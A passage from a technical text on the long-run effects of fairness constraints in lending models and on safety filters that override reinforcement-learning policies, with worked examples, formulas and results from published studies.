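Without a constraint, the bank lends to all of group B and to the safer 30% of group A. The group A borrowers gain 52.5 points on average, which raises their group's mean by 15.75. The true positive rate is 100% in group B but only 44% in group A, because the bank rejects group A applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, many of whom would have repaid.

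To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank must equalize these rates, either by lending to everyone in group A or by refusing 56% of group B. Per 100 people, the first option earns the profit from 24.8 repaid loans, and the second earns the profit from 20.6. Mixtures of the two earn an amount in between, so the bank lends to everyone. Each new borrower is expected to lose 37.5 points, and group A's mean falls by 10.5 points. Group A's outcome curve crosses zero at a lending rate of 72%, well below the 100% rate that results from the constraint.

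This result depends on group A being small. If it were more than about 21% of the population, refusing people in group B would be cheaper. Lending to group A would then stay the same, and the constraint would only reduce lending to group B. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the score distributions, equal opportunity and demographic parity each cause active harm whenever the disadvantaged group's share of the population is small enough.

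Equal opportunity can also lead to too little lending. Suppose 40% of group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while 60% of group B have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. A profit-maximizing bank lends to 40% of group A and 60% of group B, which gives a true positive rate of 93% in group A and 66% in group B. If group A is again 18% of the population, the most profitable way to equalize these rates is to cut lending in group A from 40% to 28%. Demographic parity never reduces lending to group A when the bank already lends to a smaller share of that group.

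### What the credit data showed

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, with black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times its gain from repayment, demographic parity led to so much lending that the black group's mean score fell. Under equal opportunity, the group's expected change in score was about the same as under profit maximization. When a default cost ten times as much as the gain, neither constraint increased lending enough to cause active harm.

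Equal opportunity therefore caused no active harm in the real data, although the theorems show that it can. How often it does so in practice depends on the score distributions and on how defaults affect borrowers.

Errors in the scores can make a fairness constraint more helpful. If the bank underestimates how often people in group A repay, it lends to fewer of them than it would with accurate scores. Liu and colleagues prove this for profit maximization and demographic parity, and for equal opportunity under an extra condition. A constraint that increases lending is then less likely to overshoot and cause harm. In the first example, suppose the people rated at a 50% chance of repaying really have a 70% chance. A loan then raises their scores by 7.5 points on average. Lending to all of group A now raises its mean by 21 points, compared with 15.75 under a profit-maximizing bank.

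Liu and colleagues also consider having the bank directly choose the loans that raise group A's mean score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. If the bank can give up enough profit, it lends to everyone in group A whose repayment probability is above 67%. This avoids overshooting, but the bank has to know how loans change scores.

### A hundred rounds of lending

One round of lending can't show whether harm accumulates or fades. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes lending simulations that Srinivasan, Alexander D'Amour and other colleagues ran over 100 steps. At each step, someone applies for a loan, the bank decides, and the result changes the applicant's credit score. The same person can apply again later.

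One study compared a bank that maximized profit with one that did so subject to equal opportunity. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. That group received significantly more loans as a result, but its credit scores also fell further, and the gap in scores between the groups became wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. Srinivasan notes that whether this is better or worse for the group depends on whether access to loans or credit scores matters more.

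The bank equalized the groups' true positive rates at every step, but their rates over the whole simulation were unequal. This is Simpson's paradox again, but here the bank's own decisions help create the imbalance. Suppose 50 people who would repay apply from each group in the first year, and the bank lends to 60% of them. Defaults then lower scores in group 2, so in the second year 50 people who would repay apply from group 1 but only 10 from group 2, and the bank lends to 90% of them in each group. Over both years, the true positive rate is 75% for group 1 and 65% for group 2.

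### Fairness constraints in a Markov decision process

A constraint can control what happens over a whole run only if it accounts for how each decision changes later states. In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) do this by modeling lending as an MDP. They distinguish the bank's reward $R(s,a)$ from the applicant's benefit $b(s,a)$, which might be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

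The constraint applies to the discounted state distribution,

$$D_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d^t_\pi(s),$$

which counts how often a policy visits each state but gives later steps less weight. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $D_{\pi,z}$ is this distribution for people who start in group $z$, their average benefit is

$$b_z(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} D_{\pi,z}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,b(s,a).$$

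Demographic parity requires the average benefits of the two groups to differ by at most $\epsilon$. Equal opportunity applies the same limit only to people who start out qualified, for example because they are likely enough to repay.

This version of equal opportunity avoids the kind of Simpson's paradox seen in the Google simulations. Everyone who starts out qualified counts for the whole run, even if refusals later damage their finances, so a bank can't improve its record by making fewer people creditworthy.

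Finding the best fair policy is hard if one searches over action probabilities directly, because each one affects the state distribution at every later step. Wen and colleagues instead search over state-action frequencies. Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. With the earlier notation for starting states and transitions, the problem is to

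$$\text{maximize } \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

subject to $\lambda(s,a) \ge 0$,

$$\sum_a \lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,p_S(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',$$

and

$$\left|\frac{1}{g_1}\sum_{s \in S_1,\,a}\lambda(s,a)\,b(s,a) - \frac{1}{g_2}\sum_{s \in S_2,\,a}\lambda(s,a)\,b(s,a)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the states of the two groups, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. The equation for each $s'$ sets the time spent in that state equal to the share of runs that start there plus the flow from other states. The problem is linear in $\lambda$, so standard software finds the best solution. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\lambda(s,a) / \sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')$.

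The method requires a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and groups that people don't move between. Wen and colleagues also describe a more general algorithm that learns without a model of the transitions, but it may not find the best policy.

If actions did not affect the next state, the time spent in each state would be fixed. The program's only variables would then be the action probabilities, much as in the linear program for the one-off correction.

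### When no fair policy exists

A bank can always satisfy equalized odds by refusing everyone, but Theorem 2.5 of Wen and colleagues shows that for some MDPs and some tolerance $\epsilon$, no policy satisfies demographic parity. For example, if members of group 1 start in a state worth 1 to them, members of group 2 start in a state worth 0, and no action moves anyone out of either state, the gap between the groups is 1 under every policy.

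A fair policy exists if the benefit depends only on the action, such as when all that counts is whether someone receives a loan. The bank can then ignore the state and treat everyone alike.

The theorem also shows that the best fair policy may have to choose at random. Suppose people in group 1 always receive a benefit of 0.5. People in group 2, who all stay in one state, receive 1 from a loan and 0 from a refusal, and lending to them costs the bank money. Always lending and always refusing both leave a gap of 0.5 between the groups, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. The cheapest fair policy lends to group 2 with probability 0.4, which reduces the gap to 0.1. Without a constraint, an MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness.

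### The cost of ignoring later effects

Wen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bank that keeps two numbers for each applicant, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimates the chance of repayment as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Repayment adds 1 to $\alpha$ and default adds 1 to $\beta$. A refusal also raises $\beta$, on the assumption that going without credit makes later loans harder to repay.

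Suppose an applicant starts with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, so the estimate is 75%. The bank lends only at 80% or above, so it refuses the applicant. Each refusal adds 1 to $\beta$, so the estimate falls to 60%, then to 50% after a second refusal. If the bank had made the first loan, the applicant would have had a 75% chance of reaching 80% and qualifying for another. A correction based only on the current estimate can't distinguish a refusal that denies the applicant one loan from one that leads to permanent exclusion.

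In experiments, Wen and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others that did not model the dynamics. One assumed that actions don't affect the state distribution, and it learned unfair policies. The other assumed that the distribution could change in the worst possible way at every step, and it learned policies that were fair but performed poorly. A designer who doesn't know the transitions can therefore still protect a constraint by planning for the worst case, much as fairness shields do by allowing for every order of applicants, but the loss in performance can be large.

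*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) requires fairness between groups at every step rather than over the total. Its learning algorithms have theoretical guarantees for problems small enough to list every state in a table. A stepwise constraint prevents a bank from treating one group badly for years and compensating it later. In the Google simulations, however, equalizing true positive rates at each step did not equalize them over the whole run.

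Both methods learn a new policy, but the linear program could also correct an existing one. If the designer replaces the reward with $-1$ for each action that differs from the original policy's choice and 0 otherwise, the solution is the fair policy that overrides the original least often. The designer would still need to know the transition probabilities.

### The same records can require different corrections

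The one-off correction uses only the joint distribution of score, group and true outcome, which contains no information about what happens to people after the decision. In the first lending example, group A's mean score changes as follows when defaults and refusals have different effects.

| Effect of default | Effect of refusal | Loan beats refusal above | Maximum profit | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
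| −150 points | None | 67% | +15.75 | −10.5 |
| −50 points | None | 40% | +18.75 | +27.5 |
| −150 points | −40 points | 49% | −12.25 | −10.5 |

Every row has the same scores, groups and repayment probabilities, so the bank makes the same decisions, and any correction computed from these inputs is also the same. If defaults lower scores a lot and refusals don't affect them, the mean score rises under profit maximization but falls under the equal opportunity correction. If defaults lower scores only a little, the mean rises under both rules, and rises more under equal opportunity. If refusals also lower scores, the mean falls under both rules, but falls less under equal opportunity.

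The records of the delivery robot's monitor have the same limitation. Two robots could have identical statistics on flags, contexts and dangerous actions even if one returns to the pavement when the monitor blocks an action and the other stops in the road. Blocking more actions could make the first robot safer and the second more dangerous.

To choose a correction, the designer therefore needs data on what follows each decision, or a justified model of it. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) propose using causal diagrams, which show which variables affect which others. If the dynamics are known, the diagram can serve as a simulator. Otherwise, causal assumptions can make it possible to estimate a new policy's effects from data collected under an old one. Those estimates depend on the assumptions being right, and selective labels leave gaps in a bank's data.

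### Simulations in which equal opportunity does well

The equal-opportunity rule did much better in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), which used the same lending problem as the Google team. It had the smallest gap in true positive rates of any lender tested and earned more than lenders trained or designed only to maximize profit. The most profitable fairness-trained policy earned even more, with a competitive level of fairness.

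The equal-opportunity lender's success may come partly from better information, because it had the exact score distributions and repayment probabilities. No real bank has these, and the trained policies didn't either. Yu and colleagues also measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates, which the equal-opportunity rule is meant to equalize. The rule can produce the smallest such gap and still widen the gap in credit scores, so their result is compatible with the Google simulations.

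*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) measures the credit gap directly with the Kantorovich distance, which is the smallest average change in people's scores, in points, that would make the two groups' distributions identical. A policy can meet a fairness constraint at every step and still widen this gap over a long run. The proposed method trains the lender on modified credit scores, while the real scores still determine who repays. It achieved high true positive rates in both groups and narrowed the credit gap.

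*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) is more favourable to the constraints. It uses almost the same credit data as Liu and colleagues, but models black and white borrowers until the distribution of scores settles. Equal opportunity improved the position of both groups. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group for a while, but both groups eventually did better than the advantaged group had at the start. Liu and colleagues modelled only one round, so they would have recorded only the early part of this process. They chose that limit partly because other economic changes may matter more over longer periods, and the favourable equilibrium does depend on the dynamics staying stable for a long time. The 2019 model also simplifies the data by giving both groups' distributions the same shape.

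How people respond to a decision can also reverse the effect of a constraint. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a NeurIPS 2020 study of two opposing responses. Acceptance can give people a "leg-up", because a loan or a university place helps them become better qualified. It can also cause a "lack of motivation", because people who expect to be accepted have less reason to improve. The researchers found that fairness constraints help only when the leg-up effect is stronger. When it is weaker, the constraints need to be combined with other measures.

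The results of these simulations therefore differ mostly because of their assumptions about the world. Equal opportunity tends to look good when loans improve people's prospects and the lender predicts repayment accurately, and bad when defaults are costly and the rule extends loans to people who are likely to default. Even within a single simulation, how it looks can depend on whether the measure is loans, credit scores or true positive rates. Without evidence about the actual transitions, a designer can't tell which simulation applies.

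### Applicants who stop applying

Most of these models keep everyone in the applicant pool. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* lets people leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. Without a fairness constraint, the lender appeared to become fairer, but only because disadvantaged applicants were leaving (survivorship bias).

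An equal-opportunity objective does not necessarily prevent this. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares lenders trained to promote equal opportunity with lenders trained to promote equal outcomes. Under equal opportunity, the share of women the lender reached peaked at 5–7% early in the simulation, then fell to 1.8%, 3.5% or 5%, depending on the variant of the training objective. The share of men it reached rose throughout, to 9–12%. The objective rewarded the lender for approving creditworthy applicants but did not account for people who had not applied.

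Conventional measures did not show that women had been dropping out of the applicant pool. One of the equal-opportunity lenders still ranked second on wealth and inequality at the end of the simulation. People who stop applying also leave no new repayment records, so a lender that recalibrates its thresholds learns less and less about them.

The equal-outcome objective gave almost everyone in each group an opportunity. A lender using one variant of this objective was the only one in the study that was equitable between groups, within groups and over time. *Simulating Eutopia* overstates this result by presenting it as a refutation of Liu and colleagues. Their theorems state conditions under which a constraint causes harm, so one objective can work well in a simulation without contradicting them. The result is better evidence for their broader point that a constraint's effect depends on how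 people respond to it, including whether they come back.

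## What does overriding single actions do to a plan of several steps?

Replacing an action with a safer one can make the whole run more dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a road in two moves. Moving from the kerb to the middle carries a 2% risk of collision, and moving from the middle to the far side carries 6%, so the total risk is $1 - 0.98 \times 0.94 = 7.88\%$. A corrector that replaces any action whose own risk exceeds 5% allows the first move, but in the middle of the road it replaces "go" (6%) with "wait" (4%). The robot is still in the middle, so the policy proposes "go" again, and the corrector replaces it again.

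Every action the robot carries out meets the 5% limit, but the probability of a collision after $n$ waits is $1 - 0.98 \times 0.96^n$. After two waits it is 9.7%, already more than the risk of the entire uncorrected crossing. After 20 waits it is about 57%, and after 50 it is about 87%, with the robot still in the middle of the road.

A looser limit would have been safer here, and so would a much stricter one.

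| Limit on the risk of each action | What the robot does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6% or more | Crosses in two moves | 7.88% |
| From 4% to just under 6% | Enters the road and waits in the middle | Approaches 100% |
| From 2% to just under 4% | Enters the road and then has no permitted action | Depends on the fallback |
| Below 2% | Stays at the kerb | 0%, if the kerb is safe |

The conformal method described earlier assumes that more caution never increases the loss, so a designer can't rely on it to choose this limit. Overriding at random doesn't help either. If the corrector blocks each "go" with probability one half, the total risk is 11.4%, and it rises further as the corrector blocks more often. Even keeping a running total of risk reveals the problem too late. With 5% allowed for the whole run, the first move uses 2 points, and the second move, whether "go" or "wait", exceeds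 the remaining 3. So the corrector has to consider both moves before it allows the first.

### How an override breaks a plan

Several different mechanisms can cause failures of this kind, and they call for different remedies.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose actions by the long-run value they have when the same policy also chooses the later actions. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for reaching the far side and loses 100 for a collision. Entering the road is then worth $0.9212 \times 10 - 0.0788 \times 100 = 1.33$ points, compared with 0 for staying at the kerb. With the corrector in place, the robot never reaches the far side, so entering the road carries the risk of a collision with no chance of the reward. But the policy's estimate is still 1.33, so the robot enters the road on every trip.

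An override can also put the policy in states it rarely saw in training. For example, a robot that always leaves the middle of the road after one step has little practice standing there while cars queue around it. The policy may propose poor actions in such states, which leads to more overrides and even less familiar states.

A policy with memory may also act as if its proposed action had been executed. Suppose the robot estimates its position by counting its own commands. It proposes "go", the corrector makes it wait, and the policy then proposes a left turn onto a pavement it has not reached. The designer can prevent this by entering the executed action in the policy's record, but that requires access to the policy's inputs as well as its outputs. A similar mismatch can occur when a filter is active during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in Communications of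 the ACM, recommends crediting each reward to the action the filter executed, because crediting it to the proposed action can mislead the learner.

Repeated overrides can make a system oscillate, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe chattering as a controller repeatedly issuing commands that would violate a constraint and the filter repeatedly correcting them. A drone flying towards a boundary, for example, may accelerate, be pushed back by the filter, and accelerate again at the next step. The researchers measure the jerkiness of a flight by combining the changes between successive commands into one number. In tests, they reduced chattering without changing the policy by having the filter minimize the changes to the current and next commands together, instead of only the change to the current command.

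An action that is safe now can lead to a state with no safe action left. In one of the survey's examples, a delivery drone flies between buildings in a wind. From one cell of the map, either available move lets the wind carry the drone into a building. Checking only the next step would allow the drone to enter that cell, because the cell contains no building. Some correctors, known as safety layers, replace each proposed action with the nearest one that meets the constraints at the next step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that safety layers guarantee nothing about later steps.

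A filter that looks ahead but ignores the past can allow the same risk repeatedly. In the survey's example, the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must be at most 10%, and the policy can meet this requirement if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A filter that checks only whether the requirement is still achievable from now on will allow the risky action at every step. If each use carried a 6% risk, four uses would carry a combined risk of 22%. A filter could also count past risks, but according to the survey, such filters tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also block actions because of earlier risks that did no harm.

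### What each override costs

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formula that gives the exact effect of a correction on the return. The return $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of rewards over a run, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage of an action is

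$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse it is than what $\pi$ would do, provided that $\pi$ makes all later choices. For any corrected policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\tilde\pi},\, a \sim \tilde\pi}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big],$$

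where $D_{\tilde\pi}$ is the discounted state distribution introduced with the lending MDP.

To prove this, we use the fact that the advantage at step $t$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward. When we add these terms along a run of the corrected policy, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, every $V_\pi$ term after the first appears once with each sign and cancels. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards, which averages $J(\tilde\pi)$, minus $V_\pi(s_0)$, which averages $J(\pi)$.

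If the original policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action has an advantage of zero. Steps that the corrector does not change then contribute nothing, and the change in return is the sum of the advantages of the substituted actions. These advantages are calculated under the original policy, but how often the run reaches the states where substitutions happen depends on the corrected policy.

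In the road crossing, suppose a collision has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, with no discounting. From the middle of the road, the original policy has a 6% risk of collision. Waiting once and then going has a risk of $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.06 = 9.76\%$, so each wait has an advantage of −0.0376. If the corrector lets the robot go after 20 waits, the total risk is 59.3%, which is 51.4 percentage points more than without a corrector. Because some runs end early in a collision, a corrected run contains 13.7 waits on average, and these waits, at 3.76 points each, account for the whole increase.

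Estimating the loss from logs of the original policy would have given a much smaller figure. In those logs the robot reaches the middle in 98% of runs and leaves after one step, so one would expect about one override per run and a loss of 3.7 points. Kakade and Langford call this kind of discrepancy a measure mismatch, because the estimate averages over the states the original policy visits instead of those the corrected policy visits.

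They also show how often a corrector can intervene before such estimates become unreliable. Suppose that at each step the system follows a substitute policy with probability $\alpha$ and the original policy otherwise. Let $\bar A$ be the substitute policy's average advantage over the states that the original policy visits, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. Then

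$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the prediction from the logs, and the second is an allowance for the change in states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which puts most of the weight on roughly the next hundred steps, and one override per 1,000 steps, the allowance is 18% of $A_{\max}$. With one override per 100 steps, it is 99.5% of $A_{\max}$. Since $\bar A$ can't exceed $A_{\max}$, the logs then provide almost no guarantee. A threshold corrector that intervenes in a state does so every time that state recurs, so it is even further from the range where the logs are informative.

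The formula also gives a test that needs no data from corrected runs. If every substitute has an advantage of at least zero, the return cannot fall, whichever states the corrected policy visits. For collisions, the test compares actions by $h_\pi$, the probability of harm over the rest of the run under the original policy. This probability is 9.76% for waiting and 6% for going, so a corrector using the test would have let the robot go. The original corrector compared only the risks of a single step, 4% for waiting and 6% for going. However, $h_\pi$ is harder to estimate than single-step risk, especially in states the original policy rarely visits and for actions it rarely takes.

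### When small errors grow with the square of the run's length

Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, shows how much damage unfamiliar states can do. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. If each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The first error can occur at any of the $T$ steps and may lead to states where the learner hasn't learned what to do, so each remaining step can add up to 1 to the difference.

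Ross and colleagues cite an example in which errors do grow this fast. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output, so one error makes the following outputs wrong too, until a second error happens to cancel the first. With a training error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong items in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200. If errors did not affect later items, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

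*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions about the problem, no learning algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it while acting. The paper's intuition is that the learner can't recover after a mistake.

The extra cost therefore depends on whether the expert can recover from an error. Ross and colleagues prove that this cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits and $u$ is the most that one error can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the run is, and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If it can't, $u$ can be as large as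 $T$, and the bound can again grow with $T^2$.

Both bounds apply to a corrected policy if we treat the original policy as the expert and each override as an error. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the corrector overrides 0.1% of actions. If that rate comes from logs of the original policy, the extra cost could be as high as $1000^2 \times 0.001 = 1000$, which is the most any run can cost, so the bound is useless. If the rate comes from trial runs with the corrector on, and one override adds at most 5 to later costs, the extra cost is at most 5. Designers should therefore measure the override rate on corrected runs.

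Whether a policy recovers from an override depends on the situation. If a filter nudges the delivery robot half a metre sideways on an open pavement, the policy can steer back within a few steps. A car that misses its motorway exit may need 20 kilometres to get back to its route. In the road crossing, a single wait adds only 0.0376 to the expected number of collisions, so $u$ is small, but the corrected policy is overridden in the same way at nearly every step.

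In imitation learning, Ross and colleagues address the problem by running the learner, asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adding the answers to the dataset, and retraining the learner. This method can't be used when retraining the policy isn't allowed.

### Adding a filter before or after training

How much performance does it cost to add a filter to a finished policy? Two studies address this by comparing such policies with ones that trained with the filter in place. As long as its corrections don't change over time, a filter and its environment together form a new MDP. If $c(s,a)$ is the action the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, the new transition probabilities are

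$$p'_S(s' \mid s,a) = p_S\big(s' \mid s,\, c(s,a)\big).$$

In the road-crossing example, if the policy proposes "go" in the middle of the road, the filter makes it stay there. A policy that trains with the filter can learn this and either stop proposing "go" there or stop entering the road. A policy trained without the filter learned its plan in an environment where "go" moved it forward from the middle.

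Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared the two arrangements on several control tasks:

- In the bouncing-ball task, a player decides every tenth of a second whether to hit a ball, and has to keep it bouncing for two minutes with as few hits as possible. A hit works only when the ball is at least four metres up.
- In cruise control, a car follows another as closely as possible without crashing.
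- An electrical converter raises 10 volts to 15, and has to stay within half a volt of the target with little switching.
- An oil pump keeps the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption varies, and a lower volume causes less wear.

Their filter allows only actions after which the system can still stay safe, according to a calculation based on simulations (explained in the next section). They trained policies with several sizes of penalty for safety violations, repeated each training ten times, and evaluated every policy on 1,000 runs. Policies without a filter had the lowest costs when the penalty was small, but they violated the safety requirements. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not eliminate them. For example, a policy trained with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing needed about 48 hits in two minutes and was still not safe.

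Overall, policies performed better when they trained with the filter than when it was added afterwards. In cruise control, the policy tries to minimize the accumulated distance to the car in front. With a filter added after training, that distance was 11,371, and the filter intervened 13.5 times on average. With the filter present during training, the distance was 6,912, or 39% lower. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between policy and filter, since a policy that trained without the filter may have learned an unsafe strategy that the filter has to keep interrupting. For the bouncing ball, the policy that trained with the filter was much simpler, because it never had to learn what to do in the unsafe states.

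Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, along a figure of eight. At every step, their filter computed the smallest change to the drone's commands that left a safe path over the next 20 steps. The position limits were 5% tighter than the track, so the filter would repeatedly correct a policy that tried to follow the track exactly. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points in simulation. The highest possible return was 250.

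| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, weight of 1 on corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, weight of 10 on corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

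In the last two rows, the policy also lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction, and every training run started from a state the filter had certified as safe. No version violated a constraint in tests with the filter on.

Adding the filter to the policy in the first row lowered its return from 222.1 to 200.2, a loss of about 10%. Some loss was unavoidable, because the unfiltered policy earned part of its return by breaking the limits. But training with the filter gave a return of 214.1, so about 14 of the 22 lost points were avoidable. The flights were also much smoother, with the rate of change of commands falling from 16.4 to 7.5, and to 3.8 with the heavier weight on corrections.

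A policy doesn't have to train with the filter to get most of this benefit. A small penalty for violations during training brought the filtered return to 210.3, and the standard deviations of about 14 points make the remaining difference hard to interpret. Tests on a real drone gave a similar result, with smaller standard deviations. The filtered return was 263.5 for the policy with no penalty, 311.7 for one with a penalty of 1, and 316.1 for the best policy trained with the filter. The penalized policy also changed its commands less abruptly than the best filter-trained policy (144 compared with 200). Someone who can't retrain a policy but can choose between several should prefer one that already respects the constraint most of the time.

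A policy can also learn to depend on being corrected, as the third row of the table shows. The policy with the best filtered return scored only 31.2 with the filter off. The heavier weight on corrections kept the average unfiltered return at 210.7, though with a standard deviation of 50, and every version violated constraints without the filter. A developer who trains a policy with a filter therefore has to keep using the filter after training.

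Both studies used filters designed to look several steps ahead and avoid dead ends, yet these losses still occurred. A corrector that checks only the next step would conflict with the policy's plans in the same way, and could also lead it into dead ends.

### Choosing a better substitute

When a filter blocks an action, it can often choose from several safe substitutes. The survey suggests picking the one most similar to the blocked action, or the policy's second choice if the policy ranks its options. Brorholt and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in cruise control. They kept the policy fixed and optimized only the choice of substitute across 4,000 further simulated runs.

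| How the filter chose a substitute | Cost | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To have as few overrides as possible | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| To keep the cost as low as possible | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| By the policy's own value estimates | 11,493 | 14.55 |

For one-off decisions, Joshi and colleagues looked for the correction that agrees with the original policy as often as possible. Over a run of several steps, the number of overrides is a poor guide to the loss, which also depends on how much each override adds. Choosing substitutes for low cost reduced the cost by 5.3%, closing about 14% of the gap to the policy trained with the filter, but it required 29% more overrides than choosing at random. The version with the fewest overrides had the highest cost.

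Choosing substitute actions by the policy's own value estimates did slightly worse than choosing them at random. The difference is only about 1%, so it may be noise, but it would be expected if those estimates don't account for later overrides. A designer with a simulator can do somewhat better by optimizing the substitutes for how the policy performs with the filter in place. The improvement is probably small because the filter selects actions only when it intervenes, and the rest of the time the policy drives as if there were no filter.

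## Can a filter that looks ahead keep an unchanged policy safe?

At the road crossing, the corrector checked only the immediate risk of each action, so it let the robot enter a place it could not safely leave. A filter that looks ahead allows an action only if safety is still possible from every state the action can lead to. To build such a filter, the designer first has to work out from which states safety is still possible.

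### Which states are still safe

Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards a road it must not enter. Its state is a pair $(d,v)$, where $d$ is the number of cells of pavement left (0 to 5) and $v$ is its speed (0 to 3 cells per step). At each step, the robot lowers its speed by one, keeps it the same or raises it by one, then moves at the new speed. It fails if it runs out of pavement.

A controlled-invariant set is a set of states from each of which some action is sure to keep the system inside the set. The six states with speed 0 form such a set, because a stationary robot can stay where it is. The most useful set is the largest one that contains no failures, and we can find it by elimination. We start with all non-failure states, remove every state that has no action sure to stay inside the set, and repeat until nothing changes:

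$$\Omega_{k+1} = \{\, s \in \Omega_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } \Omega_k \,\}.$$

The first round removes $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, where even braking carries the robot onto the road. The second round removes $(2,3)$, because braking there leads to $(0,2)$, which the first round removed, and keeping the same speed leads onto the road. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining 20 states are the largest controlled-invariant set, $\Omega^*$.

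| Speed | 0 cells left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A filter that checked only the next step would allow the robot to enter $(2,3)$, where braking keeps it off the road for just one more step.

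The result is the largest such set because no round removes a state from any controlled-invariant set without failures. Each state in such a set always has an action that keeps the system inside it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the removed states are unsafe, by proving that from any state outside $\Omega^*$, every policy that chooses actions based on the current state has some chance of eventually failing.

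The word "sure" makes this requirement strict. Suppose each braking command has a one-in-a-million chance of having no effect. A moving robot could then roll onto the road if enough commands failed in a row, so the elimination removes every state with a speed above 0. A filter that used the remaining states would never let the robot move.

### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of $\Omega^*$. In each state $s$ of $\Omega^*$, the safe actions are

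$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ is in } \Omega^* \,\}.$$

The filter executes the proposed action if it belongs to this set, and otherwise substitutes one that does. At $(5,2)$, for example, it allows the robot to keep its speed, which leads to $(3,2)$. It overrides an increase to speed 3, which would lead to $(2,3)$, even though the robot would take two more steps to reach the road if it braked from there.

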